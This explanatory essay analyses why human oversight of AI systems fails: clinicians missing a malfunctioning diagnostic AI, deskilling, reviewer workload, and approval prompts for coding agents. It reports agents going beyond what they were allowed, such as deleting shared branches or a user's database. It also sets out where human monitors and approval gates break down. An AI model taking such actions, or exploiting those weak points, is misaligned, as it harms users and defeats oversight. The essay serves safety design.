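In other trials, physicians ignored correct AI results. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026), five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. Without AI, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI assigned a high probability of severe disease to every one of those cases, but the cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly when they used it. Most of their errors involved one difficult form of the disease and persisted even though the AI indicated the correct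 diagnosis. Overseers need to know when to trust the system, and just telling them to trust it less would make this kind of error more common.

### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

In a trial published in November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether physicians notice when an AI system they rely on starts to fail (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). The 48 participants (11 experienced doctors, 19 residents and 18 final-year medical students) classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its recommendations so that it became less accurate after every ten recordings.

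Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The others first gave their own classification and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The second procedure is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think for themselves before they accept a machine's advice. Everyone could replay each recording as often as they liked. In the last stage, the sound and the picture of the sound wave came from different recordings, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

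| Stage | AI accuracy | AI errors in ten recordings | Participants' accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 miss | Above the AI's, below unaided |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 misses | Above the AI's, below unaided |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 misses | 58.3%, below unaided |

One group classified each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation, and its first answers serve as the unaided comparison. The accuracy of those answers did not change significantly from stage to stage, so the recordings had not become harder.

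Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the first stage, participants did worse than the AI alone. In the other three, they corrected some of its errors but did worse than people working without it. A hospital using this system would have done better to rely on the AI alone while it worked and on physicians alone once it began to fail, but someone would have had to know when to switch.

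Few participants could have told the hospital that the AI had become less reliable. Afterwards, six of the 48 reported this without prompting. When the researchers asked directly whether the AI had changed, 18 said they had noticed. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although by the end every answer it gave was wrong.

The early decline was difficult for participants to see. The procedure did not tell them which answers were right, so they could judge the AI only by how often they disagreed with it. Suppose a physician classifies eight recordings in ten correctly, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. She would disagree with the AI on about three recordings in ten in the first stage, four in the second and five in the third. An increase from three disagreements to four is no reason to report a problem to the manufacturer. In the last stage, however,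 she would disagree on eight in ten, and most participants still did not report a problem.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that answered before seeing the AI's recommendations, confidence in those first answers fell across the stages, while their accuracy held steady. The advertised 96% may have led participants to think the mistakes were more likely their own. The researchers offer this explanation tentatively because they did not design the trial to test it.

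Making participants answer before they saw the AI's answer did not help. In the last stage, those who answered first got 52.1% correct, against 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Every recommendation in that stage was wrong, so anyone who switched to the AI's answer gave up a correct one. Scores in the two groups varied so much that the gap is only about 1.7 standard errors, which could be chance, so it does not show that answering first does harm. But the same figures make a sizeable benefit in that stage unlikely.

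The trial has other limits. More than a third of the participants were students, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants had no patient to examine or other clinical information, which might have helped them spot errors, but they also weren't tired or interrupted, as they might be on a ward. The stages always came in the same order, and the mismatch between sound and picture appeared only in the last one, so nobody can tell how much of the final drop it caused. Real malfunctions may also be intermittent, or subtler than a fall to 0%.

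### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in decision tasks. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse than the AI's alone.

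Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and both the systems and the way people use them have changed since. Later results are mixed. With AI help, the cardiologists in the valve study were faster and more consistent, but their overall diagnostic accuracy did not improve significantly. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* (2026), physicians graded deposits in neck arteries from written reports. Help from the language model DeepSeek-R1 cut the junior physicians' most common error from 88 cases to 21, but in 33 of their 800 readings they were right without the AI and wrong with it. Most people would still want the help, but the AI introduced those 33 errors and the physicians failed to stop them.

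AI also now outperforms people at more tasks. The World Economic Forum piece cites a test of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65%. The strongest model scored 39% when researchers released the test in late 2023, and the leading model scored about 94% in 2026. If the pattern in the meta-analysis still holds, adding a human decision-maker will lower average accuracy on a growing number of tasks.

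An overseer who lowers average accuracy may still be worth keeping, for example if she wrongly overrides ten harmless decisions but stops one fatal one. To justify keeping her for that reason, an organisation would need evidence that she catches serious errors in particular, because people who miss rare errors in general can't be assumed to catch the rare, serious ones.

### Skills that go unused

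In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose skill and awareness of what is happening, and the less ready they are to step in when it matters. Automation takes over the routine cases that used to keep operators in practice and leaves them with the rare and difficult ones.

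Awareness can fade within a single shift. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley studied *situation awareness*, which means perceiving and understanding the relevant facts about a system and its surroundings. A person who controls a process by hand learns much of this while doing it, but someone who only watches may have to work out what is going on before acting. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop* problem. Mitchell and colleagues describe programmers so distant from the code an agent writes that they struggle to find and fix even simple faults.

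Skill takes longer to lose. The best-known measurement of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to point out these growths. In examinations carried out without the tool, doctors found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

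This was an observational study, so the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways that affected the rate. It also can't show whether the doctors had become worse at recognising growths or had got used to waiting for the tool to point them out. A few weeks of practice might reverse a change of habit, but lost skill could take much longer to rebuild. In either case, a doctor who finds fewer growths without the tool is less able to notice the ones it misses.

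Natali et al. (2025) fear that people will reach a turning point, an idea borrowed from the psychologist Gary Klein, after which they permanently lose know-how they have repeatedly delegated to machines. The colonoscopy study compared periods of a few months, so it provides no evidence for or against such a turning point.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who use AI agents while they are still learning may never acquire the skills they would need to oversee them. The World Economic Forum piece uses the hypothetical example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI, and raises the question of when that lawyer would lose the ability to recognise a strategic omission. A trainee who had never drafted a contract might not have that ability in the first place. An organisation could take years to notice this gap, because its current reviewers learned the work before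 it adopted AI.

### How the proposed remedies have performed

Cognitive forcing worked better in an earlier experiment than it did with heart sounds. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how Zana Buçinca and colleagues gave about 200 online workers advice from a simulated AI. Some workers had to get past an obstacle designed to make them think before they could accept the advice. When the advice was wrong, these workers did better than those who received an explanation with it.

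Explanations may have been a weak comparison, since the same article mentions a 2021 study in which adding them made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. Buçinca's participants disliked the obstacles, and those who already enjoyed thinking hard benefited most. The task and the participants were also very different from those in the heart-sound trial, where the physicians may have lacked confidence in their own judgement. Forming that judgement first would not have helped them much if they then assumed that the machine was more likely to be right.

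Forced delays have had mixed results. Buçinca's obstacles could include a timer that stopped people from answering too quickly. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that people did not find more rare targets when Wolfe and colleagues made them search more slowly. Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which a forced delay did make people less reluctant to report rare targets. A delay probably helps people who answer by reflex more than those who have looked carefully and decided that nothing is there.

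Wolfe and colleagues tried several methods to stop people missing rare targets, but only one worked. They inserted short bursts of images in which targets were common and told people whether their answers were right. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. Organisations can do something similar by planting test errors among real outputs.

Training is the easiest remedy for organisations to buy. The newsletter AI-Rx describes a trial in which 44 physicians took 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to spot their errors, then diagnosed six cases with optional help from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions, and these physicians still followed the faulty advice. Twenty hours of training was not enough to prevent this, though untrained physicians might have done worse. All 44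 took the training, so the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

A specific warning may be more useful than general education. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people classified samples with the help of a biased AI. Among those warned that it could make mistakes, 93% later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. The warning also reduced how much of the AI's bias people adopted. But noticing that a system makes errors is easier than catching each one. *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* (2026) measured how many errors 639 participants caught when each person's material contained 12 planted ones, including invented citations and logical fallacies. They caught 54% on average, and the most successful of the four groups caught 61%.

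Training can also steady a watcher's performance if the target never changes. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people practised a detection task over several hundred trials until it became automatic, and their performance then held steady through the watch. Such training suits a factory inspector who looks for the same crack every day, but it may not suit someone supervising an AI agent, because the agent's next error may look nothing like the last one.

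Breaks have the longest record of success. Mackworth's half-hour rest worked, and Klein and Feltmate describe a later experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks or between work with and without AI. They base these proposals on earlier research and do not test them on people who oversee AI agents. Rotation should help with fatigue, but it can't do much about the rarity of errors, because a fresh reviewer may still face only one error in a hundred outputs.

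Mitchell and colleagues and the World Economic Forum piece both recommend that overseers regularly work without AI to preserve their skill, as pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot. This seems sensible, though neither source offers a trial showing how much practice an overseer needs. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that answering before seeing the AI's recommendation might also preserve skill, even though it did not improve accuracy in their trial. It would also use up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

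## When the demands on a human supervisor become too high

Breaks, warnings and planted errors can make overseers better at their job, but an organisation also needs to know whether a person can do the job at all. Engineers in older industries work out much of this with arithmetic. They compare the time a person needs for each task with the time available, and the total amount of work with the hours available to do it. They also estimate how many errors the person will miss and how many of the person's warnings will be false. A designer has to check all four, because an overseer can have plenty of time for each task but too many tasks, or have little work and still miss too many errors.

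### The thirty-minute rule

An overseer can prevent harm only if

detection + diagnosis + decision + action < time available

The time available to an overseer runs from the first sign of trouble they can see to the last moment when intervening still works. *Human-controllable AI* defines human control partly as the capacity to make informed choices in adequate time, but gives no figure for adequate time, whereas nuclear regulators do.

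ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, starts the clock when the control room shows the operators that the plant needs a safety system. For about the next 30 minutes, the plant has to stay safe without any action from them. If the operators would need longer than that to work out what is wrong, the designers must allow the longer time. They then add the time the action itself takes:

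max(30 minutes, detection + diagnosis + planning) + action < time available

Suppose operators need 12 minutes to understand a fault and 5 minutes to start a pump, and the reactor can wait 25 minutes. On a simple estimate, they finish at minute 17, with 8 minutes to spare. Under the rule, they can't begin starting the pump until minute 30, so they finish at minute 35. That is too late, so the designers must make the pump start automatically. If the reactor could wait 40 minutes, the design would pass. The 18 minutes between the operators being ready and the rule letting them start would be a margin in case they needed longer than 12 minutes to understand the fault.

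ONR describes the 30-minute figure as a design principle, based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms they do not yet understand. The figure does not come from measurements of how long operators take. The International Atomic Energy Agency also gives 30 minutes as an example for control-room actions, and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant. Operators may still take useful actions during the first half hour, such as starting a safety system early, but they should not be able to switch off one that is working correctly while the plant still needs it.

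The guide also describes when a faster human response is believable. A crane driver can react to an alarm in much less than 30 minutes because the driver is already controlling the load, few things can go wrong, each is obvious, and the right response is always to stop. Much the same is true of a worker standing beside a factory robot with a stop button. It usually isn't true of someone supervising an AI agent, because the agent can go wrong in many ways and stopping it halfway through a job may leave things worse. Grigorev saw nothing odd on his screen until after the agent had begun deleting his database, so he had no time to diagnose the problem beforehand.

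The rule covers only the accidents that a plant's designers must plan for. Analysts who estimate overall risk instead use their best estimate of how long operators will take. Owners of older plants can argue for exceptions case by case. Half an hour also does little to help an operator who has a confusing display and no written procedure. ONR warns that time is never the only influence on how well operators perform, and may not be the main one.

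### Four seconds in a Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing made a much more optimistic assumption about the pilots of its 737 MAX. The aeroplane's new software, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS used one sensor at a time, so a faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise this as a "runaway stabilizer", a familiar fault in which a motor keeps moving part of the tail. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), assumes in its guidance that pilots will recognise this fault and complete the procedure for it within four seconds, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

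By November 2012, Boeing had evidence that some trained pilots might react too slowly. In simulator tests, one of its pilots, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", the FAA's term for failures that it expects to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aeroplane. A Boeing engineer then asked colleagues whether they should classify the failure as catastrophic, assuming that not all pilots would be quick enough. Two pilots are a very small sample, but one slow expert is enough to disprove the assumption that every trained pilot will be fast. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. It later told the committee that it could find no record of sharing them with the FAA.

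The four-second assumption affected the design through the hazard classification. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains that more severe classifications carry stricter requirements. Because Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in time, it classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". At that level, MCAS did not need a second sensor, so the design relied on the pilots' assumed skill instead.

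Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, but only by moving the stabilizer. The tests left out the other effects of a faulty sensor, which would also shake the captain's control column and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The FAA's guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and it gave no clear instructions to consider several alerts at once. The FAA approved Boeing's assessment. A panel of international aviation authorities later found no studies to support the guidance on reaction times.

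Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The pilots countered each push within seconds using their own switches, though not fully at the end, but this addressed only the symptom. A different crew had the same fault on the aeroplane's previous flight. After several pushes, the captain switched off the motor and they landed safely. The task was therefore possible, but the design needed nearly every crew to manage it.

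After the first crash, the FAA had another chance to check the assumption. AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reported that the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, told a hearing the FAA had concluded that 99 crews in 100 would react successfully within ten seconds. The FAA had also projected as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the model's service life if nobody corrected the fault. If one crew in 100 fails, 1,500 such faults would be enough to cause 15 crashes. The FAA let the aeroplane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

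Democratic staff wrote the House report, but the NTSB reached similar conclusions about the pilots' response, and Boeing has acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong, according to CBS News. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots. An organisation that relies on someone to stop an AI system could similarly time people who don't know that a fault is coming, with all the usual messages on the screen, and design for those who respond slowly.

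### Queues, fan-out and alarm floods

Having enough time for one problem doesn't help an overseer who is busy with another. The share of an overseer's time that reviews take up is

workload = arrivals per hour × review time in hours

If 12 alerts arrive each hour and each takes four minutes to review, the workload is 12 × 4/60 = 0.8, or 48 minutes in every hour. When the workload exceeds 1, the backlog grows throughout the shift unless the overseer starts to skip or skim alerts.

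The workload has to stay well below 1 because alerts don't arrive at even intervals. When several arrive together, the later ones wait. If alerts arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as average review time × workload ÷ (1 − workload).

| Alerts per hour, four minutes each | Workload | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 0.50 | 4 minutes |
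| 12 | 0.80 | 16 minutes |
| 13.5 | 0.90 | 36 minutes |
| 14.25 | 0.95 | 76 minutes |
| 15 | 1.00 | Grows without limit |

When alerts rise from 12 an hour to just over 14, the average wait becomes almost five times as long. That wait uses up the time available to deal with each problem. If a bank can recall a fraudulent payment only within 30 minutes, even a fraud analyst who is busy only 90% of the time will be too late for many payments.

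Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, note that asking for human input at every step can create bottlenecks, which is also a risk when people approve an AI agent's actions one at a time. Letting each machine run alone for longer seems to solve this. Robotics researchers use the term *fan-out* for the number of machines that one person can supervise, and estimate it as

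fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

*Neglect time* is how long a machine can run without attention, and *interaction time* is how long a person spends on it when it needs attention. If an AI agent works for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of review, the fan-out, or number of agents one person can supervise, is 20/5 + 1 = 5. The person reviews one agent while the other four work.

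Five agents is the upper limit, because it brings the person's workload to exactly 1. The agents would have to finish in perfect rotation, and the person could never pause. People also need time to remember what each agent was doing. If that takes two minutes, the interaction time rises to seven minutes and the fan-out falls to 3.9. Even three agents would then keep the person busy for 21 of every 27 minutes. Methnani and colleagues add that coordination gets harder as systems grow more complex, especially with several agents.

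Longer runs don't necessarily help either. An agent that works for 40 minutes instead of 20 probably produces more to check. If the review then takes ten minutes instead of five, the fan-out is still 5. Fan-out rises only if the person checks a smaller share of the work or the work becomes easier to check. Neglect time is also hard to measure for an agent that makes mistakes without noticing them, because it may run for much longer than is safe before it asks for help.

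Operators of chemical plants and refineries have had this problem for decades, because alarms are easy to add and each one takes a little attention. A common benchmark is an average of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator, and more than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood.

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, reports that a control valve was shut while the control system indicated it was open. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The control-room displays gave them no proper overview of the process, and too many alarms made their response less effective.

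In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Spending 30 seconds on each would have taken more than two hours of work, but they had only 22 minutes between them. Their workload, the time required divided by the time available, was therefore above 6.

An annual average would have hidden this, because one alarm every ten minutes adds up to about 52,600 a year, and another 275 would raise that total by only half a percent. The number of alarms in the worst ten minutes is what matters. One fault can set off many alarms, as the single faulty sensor did in the 737 MAX, so they are likely to arrive together just when someone needs to think. Similarly, if a set of AI agents all depend on one database and it fails, every agent may ask the person watching them for help at once.

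### How many errors get through

An overseer with enough time and a light workload will still miss some errors. The number that get through is

errors that get through = decisions × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an AI system makes a million decisions a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong, producing 1,000 errors. An overseer who catches 60% of them lets 400 through. If the organisation can tolerate only ten missed errors a year, the overseer needs to catch 99%.

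Safety analysts call the chance that a person fails at a task a *human error probability*. A 99% catch rate means a human error probability of 1%. The overseers in the experiments described earlier did far worse, with miss rates from 12%, for radiologists in the laboratory, to 47%, for paid evaluators of AI-written answers. At those rates, between 120 and 470 of the 1,000 errors would get through. The tasks differed, so we can't use these rates to predict how a particular reviewer will perform.

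To decide whether a chemical plant has enough protection, process-safety engineers often use layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the chances that each separate safeguard fails. They commonly assume that an operator answering an alarm will fail about one time in ten. They assume even this reliability only if the alarm is clear, the operator has practised the response, and there is enough time. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation has similar requirements before a nuclear plant can rely on a quick human action, including unambiguous alarms, simple actions written into the operating instructions, feedback on whether those actions worked, and regular training.

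At a failure rate of one in ten, 100 errors would get through, ten times the limit. The operator in that calculation has an alarm, but someone reading AI outputs usually has to notice the error without one.

Adding a second reviewer usually won't raise the catch rate from 90% to 99%, because some errors look normal to everyone. If each reviewer misses 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 10% of 10%, or ten errors in 1,000. But suppose 50 of the 1,000 errors look normal to both reviewers, and each also misses 50 of the other 950. Each still catches 90%, but together they miss the 50 that look normal and about three others, so 53 errors get through instead of ten. A third reviewer would barely change the total.

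It may be easier to improve the system. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, ten get through when the system makes 25 errors in a million decisions, or one in 40,000. That system would have to be 40 times more reliable than the original, and its developers would need evidence of this. A claimed catch rate also needs evidence. If an organisation planted 300 errors and its reviewers caught every one, it could be about 95% confident that they catch at least 99% of errors of that kind. If the reviewers missed a few, the test would not establish that rate.

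The limit of ten should depend on how much harm the errors cause. An organisation might accept ten misspelt names a year but not ten wrongly stopped pensions. It can set a separate limit for each kind of error, provided it also measures the catch rate for each.

### When most warnings are false

A more reliable system lets fewer errors through, but it also makes the overseer's warnings less believable. Imagine a careful reviewer who flags 95% of wrong outputs and only 2% of correct ones. Both figures are better than those of the radiologists in the clinic. The share of her flags that are real is

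(error rate × catch rate) ÷ (error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false-flag rate)

In a million outputs, she would produce these flags:

| Error rate | Real errors flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 18,000 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 19,998 | 0.5% |

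The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. As errors become rarer, the number of false flags she raises hardly changes, because nearly all the outputs are correct throughout. At an error rate of one in 1,000, she raises 21 false flags for every real one. If each flag takes a colleague ten minutes to investigate, investigating them all takes nearly 3,500 hours, which is most of a person's working time for two years. For half her flags to be real at that error rate, she could wrongly flag only about one in 1,000 correct outputs.

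This can still be worth doing if the errors are expensive. If each investigation costs £20, finding one real error takes 22 investigations and costs about £440, not counting the reviewer's time on the million outputs. A bank would pay that to stop a £50,000 mistake but not to correct a £30 one. However, people who investigate 21 false flags in a row are likely to start dismissing flags quickly, and then catch fewer of the errors that matter.

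Engineers have the same difficulty with sensors, which raise false alarms far more often than real accidents happen. In many protection systems, they install three sensors and shut the plant down only if at least two signal danger. Under the same rule, three reviewers like the one above would catch 99.3% of errors and flag only 0.12% of correct outputs. At an error rate of one in 1,000, 46% of their flags would be real errors, compared with 4.5% for a single reviewer.

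Those figures assume that the three make unrelated mistakes. Sensors with separate wiring and different designs can come close to that, but three people reading the same persuasive summary probably can't. The arrangement also triples the reviewing work. Still, comparing even two sources is better than trusting one. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted that the version of MCAS in the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker uses two sensors, while the version in the 737 MAX acted on one, although the aeroplane carried two.

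### Review backlogs in 2026

AI can increase the number of submissions without giving reviewers any more time. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, relies on volunteer moderators. According to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), its monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. Gault (2026) reported that moderators were struggling to keep up.

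An organisation in this position can find more reviewers, spend less time on each item or accept fewer items. arXiv chose the last option, limiting each person to two submissions a month from 1 October 2026. Boboris explains that before AI, people could write papers only so fast, so moderators had to restrain only a few unusually prolific authors. The cap is a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

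Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, sympathises with the moderators but objects that their available time now determines how much science enters the record, regardless of how much researchers produce. The cap also counts rejected papers and allows only three active submissions at a time. The limit protects reviewers, but it has a real drawback because it treats an author's good third paper the same as a worthless one.

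The cap may not keep the total down, either, because a limit on each author does not limit the number of authors.

A cap would not solve the same problem for software maintainers. If AI finds flaws faster than they can fix them, refusing the reports leaves the flaws in place. Leike's point that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it applies to only part of their work. A maintainer who confirms a flaw in five minutes may still need days to write a fix, test it and check that it breaks nothing else.

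## Why approving each action of an AI agent stops working

An AI agent creates a backlog of approval requests for its own user. It may run hundreds of commands to finish one job, and many products pause before the risky ones to ask the user for approval. This pause, the *approval gate*, puts a human in the loop for every action classed as risky. But each request shows the user only part of the information they need to judge it, and answering the requests wears down the attention needed to judge them.

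### One request from proposal to click

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal log of times its agents went further than the user intended. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a software project, and it can exist on a programmer's own computer, on a server shared with colleagues, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a text pattern to select some, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

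An approval gate would have stopped that command only after the agent had turned "old" into a text pattern and chosen the server's copies over the local ones. The command contained the results of those choices, but nothing in it showed that there had been other options.

A rule then classes the action as risky. If the rule is as broad as "ask before running any command", deleting a colleague's work produces the same kind of prompt as running a spelling check. Rules applied to one action at a time also miss risky combinations. For example, a user might approve copying a customer list into a folder and, ten minutes later, approve sharing that folder with a supplier. Each action is ordinary on its own, but together they give the supplier the list.

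Next, the user sees a summary, typically the command and a sentence from the agent about its purpose. It probably wouldn't show which branches matched the pattern, who made them or whether they held unfinished work. The user could find out in a few minutes, but nothing on the screen suggests they should. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

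Yes-or-no approval also loses information. The log records "approved" whether the user investigated for ten minutes or half a second. When the user refuses, the prompt has no room to explain what was wrong, so the agent may try another route to the same result. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports June 2026 remarks by Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, about agents that fixate on one destructive path, such as deleting a database in order to upgrade it. According to Brandwine, telling the agent it lacks permission doesn't help, but explaining why the action would do damage gets much better results.

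Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is safe and what might follow from it. The user in Anthropic's example wanted the branches gone so that they could get on with other work. Careful checking would have taken several minutes every time, while the harm was unlikely on any one occasion and might have affected a colleague instead. An airline pays its pilots to monitor the autopilot, but monitoring an agent takes up time that the agent was supposed to save the user.

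### Six hundred actions an hour

Suppose one person runs ten agents, and each agent takes one action a minute that needs approval. That person gets 600 requests an hour, which leaves six seconds for each. If each review takes 30 seconds, one hour of requests takes five hours to review, so five reviewers would have to work without a pause to keep up.

Thirty seconds is also a low estimate, because a reviewer can read a command in that time but can't find out what it will affect. If a proper check takes three minutes, the same agents create 30 hours of review work every hour.

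Asking for approval less often reduces the person's workload, but it makes safety depend on how the actions for review are selected. If only one action in ten needs approval, the person gets 60 requests an hour, which take half an hour to review, and the other 540 actions go ahead unseen.

### A model of a reviewer who gets tired

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how the choice of how often to ask for approval affects the reviewer's fatigue. An automatic filter gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a person, so lowering the threshold means asking more often.

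Turan assigns a cost to each outcome:

| Correct label for the action | Cost of letting it go ahead | Cost of asking the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

Letting through one action that should have been blocked therefore carries the same penalty as 50 needless questions about safe ones. Turan tried this on 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately difficult, and labelled 42 by hand as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions that should be blocked. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored the others. With a perfect reviewer, asking about all 125 would carry a total penalty of 73, and letting them all through would carry one of 1,810. The penalty was lowest with a threshold at which the system asks about almost every action.

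Turan then drops the perfect reviewer. Let ℓ be the number of requests the reviewer has handled and C their capacity, meaning the number they can handle before they tire. The chance that they catch a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, 80% at the 35th, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. Dangerous actions, which here means all those that need approval or should be blocked, can now get through in two ways:

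dangerous actions missed = those the filter lets through + the sum of 1 − r(ℓ) over those the reviewer sees

Asking more often reduces the first term and increases the second. Turan varied the threshold for each of three capacities and found what share of actions the agent should ask about to let the least danger through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to ask about | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed when asking about everything |
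|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about every action is worse than the best policy in all three rows, but even the best policy sends far more requests than the reviewer can handle. In the middle row, its 64% rate means 80 requests to someone who starts to tire after 25.

In this model, asking for approval less often improves safety only if the filter removes mostly harmless requests. Even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, so one more request at the end of a session can only help. Harmless requests do damage by pushing dangerous ones further down the queue. Suppose the 83 dangerous actions were spread evenly through the list of 125 and the reviewer's capacity was 25. The reviewer would catch about 40 dangerous actions if they saw the whole list, but only about 34 if they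 saw 80 actions picked at random.

Turan measured how the filter scored the 125 actions but simulated the human reviewer, and says that the result follows from the assumption that people tire. The assumption is reasonable, but the shape of the decline is a guess. The equation doesn't let the reviewer recover after a rest, although half-hour breaks restored performance in Mackworth's wartime radar research. It also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, which Turan acknowledges is too optimistic.

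The labels are also debatable. Turan had an AI model label the actions in the role of three different reviewers. The "pragmatic" one called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Overall agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some of the disagreement arose because Turan gave the roles different attitudes to risk. But real colleagues differ in this way too, so a company that wants a filter to separate risky actions from safe ones first has to decide whose idea of risky to use.

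### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic reported in one post that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in a later one, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that they accepted 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic contrasts the approval rate for commands with that for plans, which users reject 39% of the time. That suggests users read plans more closely, but they can also reject a plan because they wanted something else done. Neither rate measures what share of harmful actions users catch.

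Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a separate AI model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

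The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Together they would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers in this study weren't reviewing just the commands left after the classifier's screening, so they might have done better if they had known that a prompt indicated a problem.

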